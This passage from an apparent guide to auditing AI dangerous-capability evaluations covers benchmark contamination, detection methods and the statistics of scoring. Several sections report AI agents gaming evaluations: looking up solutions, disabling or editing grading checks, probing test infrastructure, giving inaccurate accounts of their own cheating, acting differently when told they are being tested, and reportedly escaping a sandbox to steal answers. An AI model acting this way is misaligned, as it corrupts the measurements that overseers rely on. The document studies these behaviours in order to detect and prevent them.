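Some biology tests avoid published sources. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the Virology Capabilities Test contains practical troubleshooting questions whose answers are not supposed to be online. SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological risk, lists three more biology tests in its *2025 in Review* that it has kept private. Keeping a test private only stops its questions from leaking directly, so an auditor should also ask where the questions came from.

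Whether derivative contamination is an error depends on the claim being tested. Angulo and colleagues count prior exposure as contamination only if it lets the model reach its score without relying on the ability being tested. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons concerns help with known weapons for people with basic training. A model that accurately recalls published papers and explains them to such a person may be giving that help, so an auditor who threw out every question with a published source would understate the danger. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, for which recall is a poor substitute for the ability to solve new problems. A leaked answer key is misleading in both cases, because a model can know the answer to one question without being able to answer related questions.

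### How far a leak moves a score

If a share ℓ of the questions has leaked, the model always solves those, and it solves the rest at its true rate p, then

score = ℓ + (1 − ℓ) × p

Suppose a model has a true success rate of 40 per cent, and its developer treats any score above 45 per cent as a warning. If 15 of the 100 test questions have leaked and the model answers all of those correctly, its expected score is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.49, or 49 per cent. On a clean test of 100 independent questions, the model would score above 45 per cent by luck about 13 per cent of the time. With the leak, it would do so about 78 per cent of the time.

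A leak inflates the score by ℓ × (1 − p), so weak models gain most. The same 15 questions add 13.5 points to a model with a true rate of 10 per cent and 1.5 points to one with a true rate of 90 per cent. This makes weak and strong models look more alike.

Assuming that the model solves every leaked question gives a worst case. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) draws on earlier work that separates memorising a question from exploiting it, because a model can memorise a question without using it to answer. If the model in the example solved only 70 per cent of the leaked questions, it would score 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 44.5 per cent, just under the line.

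Training contamination raises scores, so it can explain a result above a warning line but not one below it. An auditor with limited time should first check for it where a model has scored above a warning line. The exception is the case mentioned earlier, in which the developer has trained the model to refuse the test questions.

### Tuning on the tasks that count

The second route can inflate a score even if the training data are clean. It covers errors L1.1 to L1.3 in Kapoor and Narayanan's list. Choosing among tools or checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) produces the same winner's luck as in the earlier example of 20 equally good prompts.

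Excluding questions after seeing the results is harder to spot, because each exclusion may be justified. Say a model solves 40 of 100 questions. The evaluator reviews the 60 failures and drops ten badly written questions, which raises the score to 40 out of 90, or 44 per cent. If she had instead reviewed the 40 successes and dropped ten that looked leaked, the score would have fallen to 30 out of 90, or 33 per cent. Both scores are skewed because she checked only the failures or only the successes. She should check every question in the same way, preferably before anyone sees the model's results.

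Refusals can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two scores for a test of laboratory troubleshooting, 48.4 per cent and a "refusal-adjusted" 63.5 per cent. SecureBio, which tested the same model, adjusts by leaving out the questions that the model refuses. If OpenAI does the same, Astra refused about 24 per cent of the questions. The adjusted score is useful because an attacker might get past the refusals, but it assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. The adjustment also means that models that refuse different questions are in effect scored on different tests.

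When many developers compete on one benchmark for years, tuning builds up because they keep the techniques that suit it and drop the ones that don't. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well benchmarks measure what they are meant to, compares this to using a validation set repeatedly and concludes that it effectively contaminates the benchmark, even if developers act in good faith.

Evaluators should tune the test setup on one set of tasks and report the score on another. They choose the prompts, tools, checkpoint and exclusion rules using the development tasks, freeze those choices, and run the final tasks once. Questions from the same paper, or about the same piece of software, should stay in the same set. Evaluators should still tune thoroughly, since weak prompts would replace an overestimate of the model's capabilities with an underestimate.

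Whether it is cautious to report the higher of two checkpoints' scores depends on the claim being made. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, Astra scored 0.40 and a version trained without refusals scored 0.35. OpenAI put the higher score in its table. If two versions are equally good and their scores vary independently, the higher score will on average be about 0.56 standard deviations too high. Using it was cautious here because OpenAI was arguing that the model fell short of its warning line of 0.60. The same choice would have exaggerated the evidence for a claim that the model had passed the line.

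SecureBio had access to several checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but avoided having to choose between them. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for the checkpoint described to SecureBio as the likely release version, along with a copy of it without refusals. Anthropic also tested several snapshots of Claude Mythos 5.1. It took some of the biology scores from an earlier snapshot without safeguards because later ones tended to refuse. That reason is unrelated to which snapshot scored best, but an auditor would still want the scores of all of them.

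### How auditors look for leaked questions

The most direct method is to search the training data for test questions, usually by looking for runs of matching words. Developers can do this, but most outsiders can't, because few companies publish their training data. The result also depends on how long a run must be to count as a match. Braun notes that two well-known searches used different lengths and cleaned the text differently, so their findings aren't directly comparable. Searching by meaning also catches reworded questions, but it requires a strong language model and a lot of computing power. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that even a confirmed match doesn't prove that the model used the material to answer.

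Test designers can make the search easier by planting a canary in the test file, a string of characters that should appear nowhere else. If a model can reproduce the string, it has trained on the file. The designers have to add the canary before they publish the test, and it can't help detect training on copies of the questions that leave it out.

Membership inference estimates whether a model trained on a given text, without needing access to the training data. Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on, but they also assign high probabilities to simple or conventional text. Braun reports that a range of these methods did barely better than chance on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Higher success rates often came from a form of leakage in the comparison. Researchers had taken the "seen" texts from before some date and the "unseen" texts from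 after it, so a classifier could tell them apart by topic and style without using the model.

Weak signals from individual questions can add up over a whole test, so newer methods compare sets of questions. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three of these methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. For most of the models, published records listed the training datasets, so they could check the methods' answers. Only 201 of 335 answers (60 per cent) were right, counting inconclusive answers as not right. Adding up their results by method gives the following totals.

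| Method | How it works | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares the suspect questions with similar ones that the model has certainly not seen | 105 of 144 (73%) |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Does the same, but has a small model write the comparison texts | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| CoDeC | Shows the model another item from the same dataset first and checks whether its confidence drops | 71 of 144 (49%) |

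The first method requires comparison questions that match the suspect ones in every respect except possible use in training. Zarzecki and colleagues used benchmarks' published test questions as the comparison for their published training questions, and the method wrongly flagged two benchmarks that the developers of the OLMo 2 models had left out of training. The two sets of questions in each benchmark probably differed in difficulty or style. In that part of the study, LLM Dataset Inference was right in 12 of 18 cases and CoDeC in nine, while always answering "not trained on this" would have been right in 15.

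Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does not need unseen questions, but a benchmark contains too little text to train a generator that imitates it convincingly. With 2,000 documents per dataset, a simple classifier could tell real text from generated text without consulting the audited model, and this difference obscured any sign of memorization. With nearly the full datasets, the method gave 23 correct answers out of 32, up from 12.

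CoDeC relies on the fact that an example usually helps a model with unfamiliar material but helps little, or even hurts, with material it knows. It could separate large training collections from benchmarks the models had never seen, but not the trained-on half of a dataset from the other half. This is a serious limitation because an auditor usually needs to know whether a model has seen particular questions. The study covered mathematics, general knowledge and medical questions rather than tests of dangerous capabilities, and the largest models may behave differently.

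Another method is to write new versions of the questions and see whether the score falls. The best-known example is GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems matched to the popular benchmark GSM8K. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports drops in accuracy of up to 8 per cent. Ulurmak and Kurban note that some leading models did about equally well on both sets, and that the larger drops were in certain smaller model families. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the kinds of alteration before scoring, such as new names, new numbers or an added irrelevant detail, and publishing both scores with their uncertainty. Rewriting the questions is the only method here that addresses the distributional type, and it needs no access to the training data.

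Comparing scores on original and new questions requires a large sample. In the running example, the model would score about 49 per cent on the original 100 questions and 40 per cent on 100 new ones. The 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about −5 to 23 points, so the auditor could not rule out chance. To detect a nine-point gap four times out of five, she would need about 475 questions in each set, or somewhat fewer if she paired each new question with an old one. In biology, an expert also has to check that changing a number doesn't make the problem harder or change the right answer.

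Finally, researchers have looked for signs of familiarity in the model's internal activity. They record this activity as the model reads each question and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate suspect questions from comparison questions. A probe will use any difference between the two sets, including topic or style, so Braun built a procedure that subtracts what such surface differences could explain. He also had the probe read the model's state before the model sees the answer, since a later reading may pick up whether the model is good at the question, which is what the test was supposed to measure.

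Braun then tried the procedure on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, and it did not detect the contamination. The study's only result that looked significant had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once he allowed for the uncertainty in his own correction. He leaves open whether models have an internal signal of familiarity. For now, a negative result from this kind of probe is not evidence that a test is uncontaminated.

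### What "no contamination detected" licenses

An audit may find nothing because the test is clean or because the audit was too weak to find a leak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how to tell these apart. Their key quantity is the efficacy of a detector, e. It is the difference between the detector's average score on seen and on unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen ones. For an audit of m questions that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and catches a real leak 80 per cent of the time, the smallest leaked share it can find is roughly

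smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 / (e × √m)

With an efficacy of 1 and 100 questions, this comes to 25 per cent, so the 15 leaked questions that pushed the model over the threshold would be too few to detect reliably. By the same approximation, the audit would catch them about 44 per cent of the time, and it would need about 275 questions to reach 80 per cent. With 100 questions, the audit would more likely than not report "no contamination detected" even though the leak had changed the test's conclusion.

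An efficacy of 1 is not pessimistic. Shihab and colleagues further trained a small model on four copies each of 200 benchmark questions and compared it with a twin that had the same further training without them. Measured in units from the clean twin, word-for-word copies shifted the detector's score by 1.01, reworded copies by 0.70 and copies with shuffled word order by 0.44. Training on the answers alone produced no shift distinguishable from zero, so a detector of this kind gives an auditor little assurance that an answer key hasn't leaked. The conditions ranked in the same order in all five repetitions, though the differences between neighbouring conditions were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

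The formula also overstates how often the small audits it recommends will catch a leak. In nine cases where Shihab and colleagues could check it, audits planned to catch a leak 80 per cent of the time caught it between 1 and 74 per cent of the time. Simulating the actual test worked better, producing plans with detection rates of 79 to 92 per cent for eight of the nine cases and no plan for the ninth. They also devised a way to certify a minimum leaked share, but at realistic group sizes it never certified anything above zero. Certifying a leak of 10 to 20 per cent would have required groups of roughly 3,500 to 79,000 questions.

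These calculations require questions known to be in the model's training data and similar questions known not to be. Outsiders usually have neither for a commercial model, so they can't calculate the power of their audit. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that "no contamination detected" describes the result of one method with one level of access. An auditor could report instead, "We searched the full training data for runs of matching words and found none of the 100 questions. We did not look for reworded questions or source papers." If she used a statistical detector, she should add the smallest leak it could have found. The finding also applies to only one model, because the next model's training data may include a copy of the questions posted in the meantime.

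Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using training data records as the main evidence, with statistical tests in support. For direct, derivative and temporal contamination, the developer therefore usually has to do the check or give someone else access to do it. An outsider who can't check should write "unknown", which Angulo and colleagues accept as a valid answer.

### What developers reported in 2026

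OpenAI gives an unusually clear account of contamination in a cyber test. ExploitBench asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI warned that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one that had become public later and exploited that instead. An attacker could also use a recalled flaw against software that nobody had updated. But OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws, and recalling a published flaw is little evidence that a model can find unknown ones.

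OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test using only flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still took control of the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which training contamination can't explain because no published account existed. The first score was unreliable, but the better test still supported the conclusion that Astra had dangerous cyber abilities.

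For biology, OpenAI relied mainly on unpublished material. Scientists with doctorates wrote the troubleshooting test from 52 procedures they had used themselves, and they had to change several steps of any that had been published. Three new tests for OpenAI's highest threshold use collaborators' unreleased laboratory data. The protein in the mutation test is well studied, so the model's training data might have included some of the results. OpenAI gave the model the measurements for about half the mutations, including the well-studied ones, and scored it on the others. Astra scored below the warning line on all three tests, which contamination would have made less likely.

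Anthropic's practice is harder to assess. According to an outside summary of its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company filtered test material out of the training data but regarded some leakage as inevitable. On a coding benchmark, it had a Claude model compare each solution with the reference solution and rate how likely the solution was to be memorised. In the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic does not report a contamination check alongside its automated tests for the lower biological threshold, and it refers readers to earlier cards for details of the tests.

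A reader can still work out how large a leak would have to be to matter. If a model scores s and the line is at T, the true rate is below the line only if the leaked share exceeds

(s − T) / (1 − T)

This again assumes full marks on everything that leaked, and it ignores chance.

| Test | Score | Line | Leaked share that would explain the excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, long virology task 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 5% |
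| Anthropic, long virology task 2 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 35% |
| Anthropic, Virology Capabilities Test | 0.58 | 0.221 | 46% |
| OpenAI, laboratory troubleshooting | 0.484 | 0.364 | 19% |

(The lines for the last two tests come from the scores of human experts. For the long tasks, the share refers to marks rather than questions.)

The task 1 result is fragile, because a leak worth 5 per cent of the marks could explain it. Leakage is a much less plausible explanation for the Virology Capabilities Test result, because nearly half the questions would have to have leaked. A false alarm on task 1 would not have changed Anthropic's decision, because Anthropic already treated its earlier models as having passed the lower threshold and applied the corresponding safeguards.

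## Check whether the model found answers during the test

Even if the training data are clean, a score can mislead because the model could find the answers during the test. In Kapoor and Narayanan's scheme, this is an illegitimate feature (L2), like the prescription that reveals a patient's high blood pressure. It mostly affects agents, which are models that evaluators give tools, such as a command line, and leave to work through many steps. An agent can open files and often web pages, so it may find a clue that the evaluator didn't mean to provide. Using new questions prevents training contamination, but it doesn't stop an agent from finding a solution left on the test machine.

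### Found answers, fooled graders and leaky test software

In late 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its own past tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* sorts the cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model gets information that improperly reveals the solution. In grader gaming, the model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to score well without doing the intended task.

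Solution contamination and grader gaming both occurred on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models must fix real bugs in open-source software. Programmers have since fixed all of these bugs, so a model with internet access can look up the newer version and copy the fix. CAISI found OpenAI's o3 doing this, which is solution contamination because a programmer facing a new bug has no later version to copy. In an example of grader gaming, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, and it switched off the check instead. Solution contamination can also happen without internet access. CAISI once accidentally left a solution in a configuration file, and agents found it there.

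Sometimes the software that runs the test gives the model the answer. Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, lets companies submit their own agents to a leaderboard. Its organisers found that one company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. Another had uploaded the test files with its agent and said this was an accident. In several runs, a third company's agent downloaded solutions from the internet and put them in the instructions it prepared for itself. The organisers removed the first two companies from the leaderboard and changed the third company's scores on those runs to zero.

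The three problems leave different evidence. If the model looked up a solution, the transcript should show the search or the opened file. A reviewer can detect grader gaming by comparing the submitted solution with the intended one. If the test software supplied the answer, the transcript may only show the model solving the problem quickly, so an auditor has to read the software's prompts, files and code.

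Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, checked nine set-ups on a public leaderboard for agents to see whether test material could have reached the model through its training data, through searches during the test, or through the test software. They marked a route as closed only if they had complete evidence, and none of the 27 routes (three for each set-up) met that standard. They confirmed that the test software had leaked material in four set-ups. They did not confirm any leak through searches in the nine set-ups, but searching could have turned up answers. Of 40 queries about 20 SWE-bench tasks that they typed into a search service, seven led directly to the solution and 23 to part of it. They don't claim that any of this raised a score, which would take a separate experiment to show.

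Scoring errors can also lower a model's score and make it look less dangerous than it is, for example when a scorer rejects a correct but unexpected solution. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that many tests for agents have flaws in how they set up or score the tasks.

### Why attempts far outnumber successes

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used AI models as reviewers (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Three models read each transcript alongside the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating, and CAISI averaged their confidence. People checked every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported. The models may have missed others, so the figures are lower bounds.

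| Test | How models cheated | Type | Share of all runs in which cheating succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | Finding solutions online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Copying from a newer version of the software | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks, or writing code that suits only the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Knocking a server offline without using the specified flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

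(Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which a player proves success by submitting a secret string called a flag. CVE-Bench asks a model to exploit a known software flaw.)

These rates are averages over several models, and most of the models never cheated successfully on the first two tests. All five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so its own rate was 1 per cent. On Cybench, GPT-5 accounted for three of the four cases and o3 for the other. An auditor can't assume that a new model will behave like the average of older ones.

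The cheating rates also count failed runs in the denominator, so they can look small even when cheating accounts for much of a model's score. If a model passes 12 per cent of the tasks on a hard test and cheats successfully on 4.8 per cent, cheating accounts for two-fifths of its passes. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so repairing those tasks would have removed much of the cheating.

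In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published much higher numbers in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, but they count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. AISI defined cheating as any action that was outside the task's scope or that the rules forbade, without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone. An AI monitor read the transcripts of five models on hacking tasks, and every model attempted to cheat in some runs. A Chinese news report, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), gives the rates. GPT-5.4 made an attempt in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6 per cent) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4 per cent). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent.

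AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and it suspects that the details of a model's training matter more. With 475 runs per model, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the ranking among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

AISI's average of 11 per cent and CAISI's 0.3 per cent would imply that about one attempt in 37 succeeded, but this is only a rough guide because the figures come from different models and tasks. CAISI's transcripts show why the success rate might be low. All 14 models in one part of its review tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, some of them in most of their runs, and no guess was right. Some models weakened their own copy of a program they were supposed to attack, which had no effect on the real target. Others edited the tests that would grade their work, but the scoring system restored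 the original tests before using them.

The share of attempts that succeed therefore depends on how well the evaluator built the test. The same model could inflate its score slightly on one test and greatly on another. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, describes a much leakier case. Dreadnode, a security company, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and audited every run. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating:

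honest solve rate = 0.415 × (1 − 0.371) = 0.261

Passes obtained by cheating made up about 15 per cent of all runs, roughly 50 times CAISI's figure for Cybench. Besides searching the web, the models read flag files that the test infrastructure had left accessible. For some models, the pass rate was up to five times what it was with the cheated passes excluded. An error of that size could easily push a model's score over a warning threshold.

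Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to attempting to cheat when asked, and they described the attempt as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they said a forbidden action was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning wasn't much more reliable, since it often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. A reviewer therefore needs to check the model's actions as well as its account of them.

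### Scoring a run in which the model cheated

Once evaluators find a cheated run, they have to decide how to score it, and that choice can matter more than anything else in the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

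When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheated runs | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval | What this assumes |
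| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Without cheating, the model would have failed every one |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done as well as on the remaining runs |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | It would have solved every one |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) states that the horizon of leading models doubled every four months in METR's original data. At that pace, the difference between scoring rules equals about a year and a half of AI progress. The interval for the middle estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

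A simple formula shows why none of the three rules is neutral. Suppose that in n runs a model solves s tasks honestly and cheats in c runs. Let q be the share of the cheated runs that it would have solved if it had been unable to cheat. Then

honest success rate = (s + q × c) / n

Evaluators can't observe q, the share of cheated runs in which the model would have succeeded without cheating, so each rule for scoring those runs assumes a value for it. Suppose that in 20 runs the model succeeds without cheating in six, fails without cheating in four and cheats in ten. Counting the cheated runs as failures assumes q is 0 and gives a success rate of 30 per cent. Counting them as successes assumes q is 1 and gives 80 per cent. Discarding them leaves six successes in ten runs, or 60 per cent, which is the same as assuming q is 0.6.

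The right value of q depends on why the model cheated. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, q might be 0.1 and the true rate 35 per cent, so discarding the runs would exaggerate the danger. If it takes any shortcut it notices, even on tasks it could do without cheating, q might be 0.9 and the true rate 75 per cent. METR's standard rule would then understate the model's ability by 45 points and give serious false reassurance. The score under that rule isn't a guaranteed minimum, because any cheating that the reviewers missed still counts as success.

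Discarding runs causes a further problem when cheating is concentrated in certain tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a high horizon, which explains why the interval is so wide. Other models have also cheated on long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a METR report from May 2026, in which reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

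A better remedy is to close the loophole and repeat every run on that task, including the honest ones. Suppose a model can solve a task half the time and cheats whenever it gets stuck. In ten runs, it solves five honestly and cheats in five. If the evaluator repeats only the cheated runs, the model will solve two or three of them, and its score will be about 75 per cent instead of 50, because all five runs the evaluator kept were successes.

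METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on the developer's own numbers, and METR's test was meant to be an independent check.

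METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the general procedure for testing models, which involves about 1,000 runs, six for each task. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and settle the final scores. METR also warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, so two of the three results for GPT-5.6 Sol would be unreliable even without the cheating.

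METR changed the tasks for its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November. According to Newsroom America, it added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. Longer tasks help with the shortage of data at the top of the scale. Human scoring removes the automatic scorer that a model might exploit, though a model can mislead people too. Neither change settles what to do with a run in which the model cheated.

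Cheating can also be evidence of a dangerous ability. A model that extracts hidden tests from the software around it has shown some skill at getting information it wasn't supposed to have, even though it hasn't shown that it can do the assigned programming task. AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure infrastructure. Scoring that run only as a failure would be correct for the task but would leave out the most important thing the model did, so evaluators who test for cyber capabilities should report such runs separately.

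### When online search is legitimate

Real attackers can search the web, so an evaluator who cuts off the internet may underestimate what they could do with the model. But an evaluator who allows unrestricted search may measure only how well the model finds a published answer key. Evaluators can decide what to allow by using CAISI's definition of solution contamination, which depends on what information would be available in the real setting that the test imitates. As with the other L2 errors, the right choice depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support.

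| What the model used | Legitimate for a claim about | Illegitimate for a claim about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation or public source code | Attacks on publicly available software | Attacks on software whose code is secret |
| A published method of exploiting a known flaw | Attacks on systems that nobody has updated | The discovery of unknown flaws |
| Overloading a server | Taking the server offline by any means | The exploitation of a particular flaw |
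| A posted solution to the test puzzle | Nothing beyond the puzzle | Any real target |

The last row is the clearest case. No walkthrough exists for a system that nobody has broken into, so a model that depends on walkthroughs would fail there. The middle rows are more contentious, since an attacker who wants a server offline doesn't care which flaw they use. CAISI counts using a different flaw as cheating on CVE-Bench because the test is supposed to measure whether a model can exploit a specified one. If a developer used the same transcripts to argue that its model couldn't disrupt a server, excluding those runs would be a mistake.

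CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the agency changed its tests. Models mostly used the internet to install software packages, and on hacking tasks they also consulted documentation and a public database for factoring large numbers. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline. In hacking tests, it lets models install packages and visit a list of approved websites. It also found that an old rule barring models from looking up any additional information about a flaw was too strict, because human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it. The new rule lets models download source code but still bans detailed analyses of the flaw and ready-made attacks.

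An approved list of sites is a compromise that weakens any claim that a model lacks an ability. An attacker's model wouldn't be limited to those sites, so a low score with restricted access supports only a claim about restricted access. Evaluators could avoid much of this conflict by writing tasks with no published solution and leaving internet access on, though this is harder for tests built from past events. The flaws in OpenAI's second version of ExploitBench were too recent for Astra to have trained on, but they were public by the time of the test, so an auditor would still want to know what the model could look up.

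### Closing the loopholes

The simplest fixes are technical. Evaluators can delete leftover solutions from the test machine, restore the scoring files before grading, and score the work with extra tests the model has never seen. They can also block internet access, but isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, to try to steal the test's answers (Fortune, 2026).

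Telling the model not to cheat helps less reliably. In Dreadnode's experiment, the strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and instructions made four models cheat more. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure, so an auditor who looked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a case in which the cheating rate was 80 per cent both with the original prompt and with an added request not to cheat. The rate was 95 per cent with a request to use only the methods the designer intended.

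Clear rules are still worth writing, partly because they make transcripts easier to judge. For example, CAISI's AI reviewers raised fewer false alarms after the agency rewrote its prompts. But evaluators also have to enforce the rules. If they forbid web searches but count passes from models that searched anyway, they reward models for ignoring the instructions.

A developer might also cite its model's low cheating rate on another test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), for example, reports results that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026 for 25 scenarios designed to reveal cheating. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. A low rate on these scenarios is a good sign, but it may not hold on a test that has different loopholes or that the model is less likely to recognise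 as a test.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted models to take a shortcut. The model took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 against 53 per cent). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

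peralice also came close to dismissing some real cheating. An automatic grader had flagged several of Fable 5.2's runs, and the model's descriptions of its own work sounded so honest that the grader seemed to be at fault. A closer look at the code showed that it used different numbers from the ones the model had described, and that the differences changed what the solution did.

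## Check the groups, grading and sample size of an uplift trial

In an uplift trial, the evaluator measures people instead of a model, so most of the errors to look for are familiar from medical trials. Members of the control group may use AI without permission, participants may drop out, graders may guess who had help from AI, and a small sample may hide a real effect. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran an eight-week laboratory trial comparing 153 novices with and without AI. Hong and colleagues published the trial in February 2026, and it is a good one to check step by step because their report covers nearly everything from recruitment to analysis.

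### Assigning people to groups

Active Site advertised for participants at Boston universities, on social media and at community events, and paid them by the hour with a bonus for finishing. Most were undergraduates. Whether novices are the right people to test is a separate question from whether the trial compared the two groups fairly.

All participants took a four-hour course in using AI before learning which group they were in. If only the AI group had taken it, nobody could have separated the effect of the models from that of the course. An independent statistician then assigned participants to groups at random. The random numbers came from a public source at times fixed in advance, so nobody could keep redrawing the groups until they got the ones they wanted.

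Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but they can still differ in any single trial. In this trial, 15 people in the AI group had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with seven in the control group. The AI group also scored slightly higher on prior biology experience (5.0 against 4.4 out of 30). Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. If they had any effect, they probably favoured the AI group, so they can't explain why it did no better on the main outcome.

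*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, recommends measuring people's expertise and experience with AI first, then balancing the groups on both. Active Site balanced its groups only by morning or afternoon session, because it needed enough workstations for each session.

The two groups worked in separate rooms, which made it harder for controls to look over the shoulder of somebody using AI. But any difference between the rooms, such as less reliable equipment in one, would look like an effect of AI. An auditor should ask whether the groups swapped rooms or staff checked that the equipment worked equally well in both.

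### When controls use AI and the AI group doesn't

Active Site blocked AI tools on the control group's laptops and network, including the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. It also blocked email and messaging, and let people read online forums but not post questions. These measures applied only during sessions. At other times, Active Site relied on rules against using AI for help with the tasks or studying for them at home.

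The opposite problem is people in the AI group who don't use it. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early trial with GPT-4, some participants who had the model answered questions without it. Both problems shrink the measured effect. The earlier formula covered only controls who use AI, and the full version is:

observed difference = true difference × (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

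Suppose using AI would raise a person's chance of success by 20 percentage points, and 95 per cent of the AI group uses it. The last column shows how many people the trial would need if 250 per group would be enough with perfect separation.

| Controls using AI | Observed difference | People needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19 points | 280 |
| 5% | 18 points | 310 |
| 30% | 13 points | 590 |

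The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the groups, so it grows much faster than the effect shrinks. If 30 per cent of controls use AI, a trial planned on the assumption that none would has less than half the people it needs.

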